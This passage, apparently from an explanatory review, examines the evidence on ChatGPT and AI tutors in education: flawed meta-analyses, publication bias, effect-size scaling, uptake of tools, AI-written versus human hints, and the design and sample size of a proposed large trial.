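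The retraction doesn't settle what the underlying studies are worth, and 31 of the 51 also appear in Deng's review. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, went back to the studies behind both averages. Wang and Fan's 51 included a duplicate, a paper that had itself been retracted, one with no comparison between a ChatGPT group and a control group, and another meta-analysis. Lawson and colleagues removed these and a few others, and then checked how each remaining study had compared its groups:

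| Comparisons between ChatGPT and a control group | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Total checked | 63 | 46 |
| No clear, direct measure of learning | 15 | 10 |
| ChatGPT available during the final test | 7 | 8 |
| Both groups had the same teaching methods | 11 | 4 |
| Groups had different teaching methods | 19 | 17 |
| Too little information about the methods | 33 | 25 |
| Clearly matched on methods, practice and time | 6 | 3 |

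In one translation study, the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT to translate the text in the final test while the other group translated it by hand, so the result measures assisted performance rather than learning.

Where the teaching methods differed, the ChatGPT group nearly always had the advantage, such as feedback that the other group didn't get. An ordinary worksheet with feedback might have helped just as much. In Deng's collection, 27 comparisons favoured ChatGPT on a direct test of learning that students took without it, but only one was clearly fair. Eleven were unfair, and there was too little information to judge the other 15.

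An experiment with missing information may still be sound, though. If Lawson and colleagues assumed that every unclear study met their criteria, 43 of Deng's 63 comparisons would pass. Evaluations of tutoring systems have similar problems, since the Cognitive Tutor came with its own textbook and classroom activities.

Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had made much the same case against Deng's average. They argue that an effect means little unless researchers describe what the ChatGPT group did, describe what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the studies they checked met all three conditions. They add that the average could be too low as well as too high. Weidlich is also an author of the later audit, so the two papers aren't independent.

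### Studies that nobody published

Even fair experiments can give a misleading average if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Small studies are especially prone to this bias because chance can give them large effects in either direction. Liu, Zuo and Lu found larger effects in studies with 21 to 40 participants than in studies of other sizes, which is a warning sign of this bias.

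Statisticians can estimate how much publication bias has raised an average. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* applied such a correction to Wang and Fan's data and found no remaining evidence of a benefit. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues corrected a much larger set of 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. The corrected average was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected one, with a plausible range from 0.000 to 0.323.

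This is almost identical to Contractor and Reyes's 0.19, although the methods were very different. Contractor and Reyes excluded weak designs, while Bartoš and colleagues included a wide range of studies, some of them on older AI tools, and applied a statistical correction. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but some of it must be luck. The effects in Bartoš and colleagues' larger collection varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.52 to 1.91 SD, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool.

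The averages for tutoring systems may need a similar correction. In Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review of school mathematics, only the studies in peer-reviewed journals showed a gain on average. Comparing a corrected average for AI chatbots with an uncorrected one for tutoring systems would be unfair.

### Which standard deviation?

Two studies can also report different effect sizes for the same improvement because they divide by different standard deviations. *StudentBench* is a good example. Northcutt and colleagues subtracted each student's first score from the second to get a learning gain. They then set their margin for calling AI and human tutors equivalent at 0.25 SD of those gains, which came to 4.09 percentage points. That makes one SD of gains 16.4 points:

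4.09 ÷ 0.25 = 16.4

The AI tutors' advantage over no tutoring was 6.15 points, which is therefore 0.38 SD of gains:

6.15 ÷ 16.4 = 0.38

Most reviews of tutoring systems use the SD of test scores instead. Scores usually vary more than gains, because a strong student tends to score high on both tests and a weak student low on both, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that difference. If both tests have the same spread, the relationship is:

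SD of gains = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

Here r is the correlation between students' first and second scores. Suppose the scores have an SD of 20 points, which is roughly right for *StudentBench*:

| Correlation between tests (r) | SD of gains (points) | 6.15 points in SD of gains | 6.15 points in SD of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.67 | 16.2 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 12.6 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

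The middle row is close to the *StudentBench* result. Students learned the same amount in every row, yet the effect size measured in standard deviations (SD) of gains ranges from 0.31 to 0.49. On the scale that most reviews use, the AI tutors' advantage was about 0.31 SD.

That equals Ma and colleagues' average for randomised studies of tutoring systems, but it doesn't show that the two are equally effective. Ma's comparison groups were mostly learning the same subject in some other way, while the *StudentBench* control group watched unrelated videos. *StudentBench* also excluded students with very low or very high first scores, which narrowed the spread of scores and so raised the effect size.

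### Being offered a tool and using it

The Middlebury students' gain of 0.28 SD on the first test is an average that includes the 30% or so who had permission to use AI but didn't use it. If permission alone made no difference to those students, the entire gain came from the other 70%:

effect of using the tool = effect of being offered it ÷ share who used it

With these rounded figures, dividing 0.28 by 0.70 gives 0.40 SD, close to the 0.41 that Contractor and Reyes calculated. This estimate applies only to students who use AI when they are allowed to. Students who did not use AI might have gained less, or nothing, if they had been required to use it.

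A school that buys a tool gets the effect of offering it to students, who may or may not use it. A laboratory experiment in which researchers sit every student in front of a tutor measures something closer to the effect of using it. This is another reason early studies of tutoring systems, such as the one-week ASSISTments experiment, show larger effects than big school trials.

Simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students who were training to be tutors. In some lessons, the trainees could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback on a written answer. These were the scores in a lesson on how to respond to a pupil's mistake:

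| Trainees | Lessons completed | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Used the feedback | 188 | 64% |
| Had the option but got no feedback | 386 | 56% |
| Never had the option | 94 | 73% |

Trainees who used the feedback scored 8 points higher than those who could have asked for it but didn't. Trainees who never had the option scored higher than both groups, so the 8-point gap is not good evidence of a benefit. The comparison with this third group is also imperfect, because for some lessons there were periods when everyone could ask for feedback. Across all seven lessons, users scored 0.10 SD higher than everyone else. After adjusting for how likely each person was to ask for feedback, Thomas and colleagues found reliable benefits in two lessons, of 0.28 and 0.33 SD.

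It isn't entirely clear how often trainees used the feedback. The paper's text says that a third of the lessons with the option ended without feedback, but according to its own counts, trainees used feedback in only about a third of them (568 of 1,671).

Use can be far lower when nobody requires it. Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem", after the small share of students who use popular mathematics programs as much as the developers recommend. If 5% of a school's students did so and gained 0.4 SD while the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.02 SD, which no ordinary evaluation would detect. A report on the 5% alone would make the program look excellent, and those students may well have been the most motivated to begin with.

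Low use can also make an experiment uninformative. *SKOPE-IT (Shareable Knowledge Objects as Portable Intelligent Tutors)*, a project from before ChatGPT, added tutoring conversations to ALEKS. The two groups received too similar an amount of tutoring, partly because students in the control group also got some of the conversations, and their learning gains did not differ reliably. Students who took part in more conversations did learn more, but that comparison was not randomised.

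### Human and AI help inside the same tutor

The cleanest way to compare human-written and AI-written help is to put both in one tutoring system and keep everything else the same. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, did this with OATutor, a free tutoring system for mathematics. They recruited 274 adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website and randomly assigned them to hints written by experienced student tutors, worked solutions written by ChatGPT, or no hints. Everyone took a three-question test, practised on five problems and then answered the same three questions again. All the groups learned whether their answers were right and could ask for the answer to a problem, so the experiment tested what an explanation adds to the answer.

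People given ChatGPT's solutions improved reliably more than people given no hints, but people given human-written hints did not. The two kinds of help did not differ reliably from each other. The paper's title calls them equivalent, which is too strong, because with about 90 people in each group the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 SD.

The researchers had also removed every problem for which ChatGPT's solution failed a check. The December 2022 version they used failed on 32% of the problems. Asking ChatGPT ten times and keeping the most common answer cut the failure rate to almost zero in algebra and 13% in statistics. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, so the finding that good AI-written explanations can help probably matters more now than the error rate.

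Later work supports this. According to *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), GPT-3's explanations in ASSISTments were more effective than no support and matched teachers' explanations. The review also describes a less successful test with logic proofs, where a model's hints were 75% accurate but often did not justify a step or lead students towards the best solution.

The saving in labour could be large. Pardos and Bhandari report that writing the hints for one mathematics problem and entering it in a simple tutoring system takes 11 to 25 minutes, and that a textbook's worth can take a full-time employee a year.

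But we can learn little about chatbots as such from these experiments, because OATutor selected the problems, checked the answers and controlled what help was available, and learners couldn't ask ChatGPT anything. Borchers and Shou also point out that hints are only one part of what a tutoring system does, and suggest building language models into such systems instead of replacing the systems.

A benefit is also harder to find when the alternative is already good. Walker and colleagues list several studies in which AI tools produced no immediate gain over static materials or an ordinary practice platform. A tool can therefore produce gains compared with no tutoring but add nothing to software a school already has.

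### The trial still to run

None of the trials described so far randomly assigned students to a full tutoring system, a general-purpose chatbot or a generative tutor and then gave them all the same test. Such a trial would need at least four groups working on the same mathematics topics:

| Group | Help during practice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | The software marks final answers only |
| Tutoring system | Feedback on each step, graded hints, mastery requirement |
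| Chatbot | A general-purpose model with no instructions to teach |
| Generative tutor | The same model, with step checking, limits on answers and a mastery requirement |

Comparing the last two groups would show what the teaching design adds to the model. Comparing the tutoring system with the generative tutor would show whether a language model improves on the older software when both require students to do the work.

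All four groups should have the same amount of practice time in class, and their teachers should get the same amount of training. Students should also use their tools for homework, because supervised lessons alone would not reveal the temptation to have the tool do the work. The main results should include every student who was offered a tool, with use recorded separately.

People who worked on none of the tools should write a test of the material. Students should take this test and a standardised one, both on paper and supervised. Some students should retake the test of the material six months later. Walker and colleagues found that the studies reporting lasting gains followed up after only three days to a week, and that there is no evidence yet on whether gains last longer.

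The trial should run for two school years. The seven-state trial of the Cognitive Tutor found a reliable gain only in the second year, and the losses in the Chinese county took about six months to reach their full size. Models will improve over the two years, so the researchers should update the chatbot and the generative tutor together.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the trial needs this many students in each group:

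2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

That assumes the researchers assign students one by one. In practice they should assign whole classes, because classmates share answers and screens. But students in the same class tend to have similar scores, so each extra student adds less information. If classes have 25 students and 15% of the variation in scores is between classes, the study needs 1 + 24 × 0.15, or 4.6, times as many students, which is about 1,800 per group.

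Adjusting for earlier test scores could halve the number of students needed in each group, to 900 in 36 classes. Four groups would then need 3,600 students, or 4,500 in 180 classes to allow for a fifth of the classes dropping out. A trial of this size is feasible, since the 19-university trial had 7,200 students and the seven-state trial had nearly 10,000 a year.

A larger trial would be needed to show that the tutoring system and the generative tutor are equally good. The tutoring system may raise standardised test scores by only 0.2 SD more than ordinary practice does, so with an equivalence margin of 0.2 SD, a generative tutor that taught no more than ordinary practice could be judged equally good. Halving the margin to 0.1 SD would require about four times as many students, or roughly 18,000.
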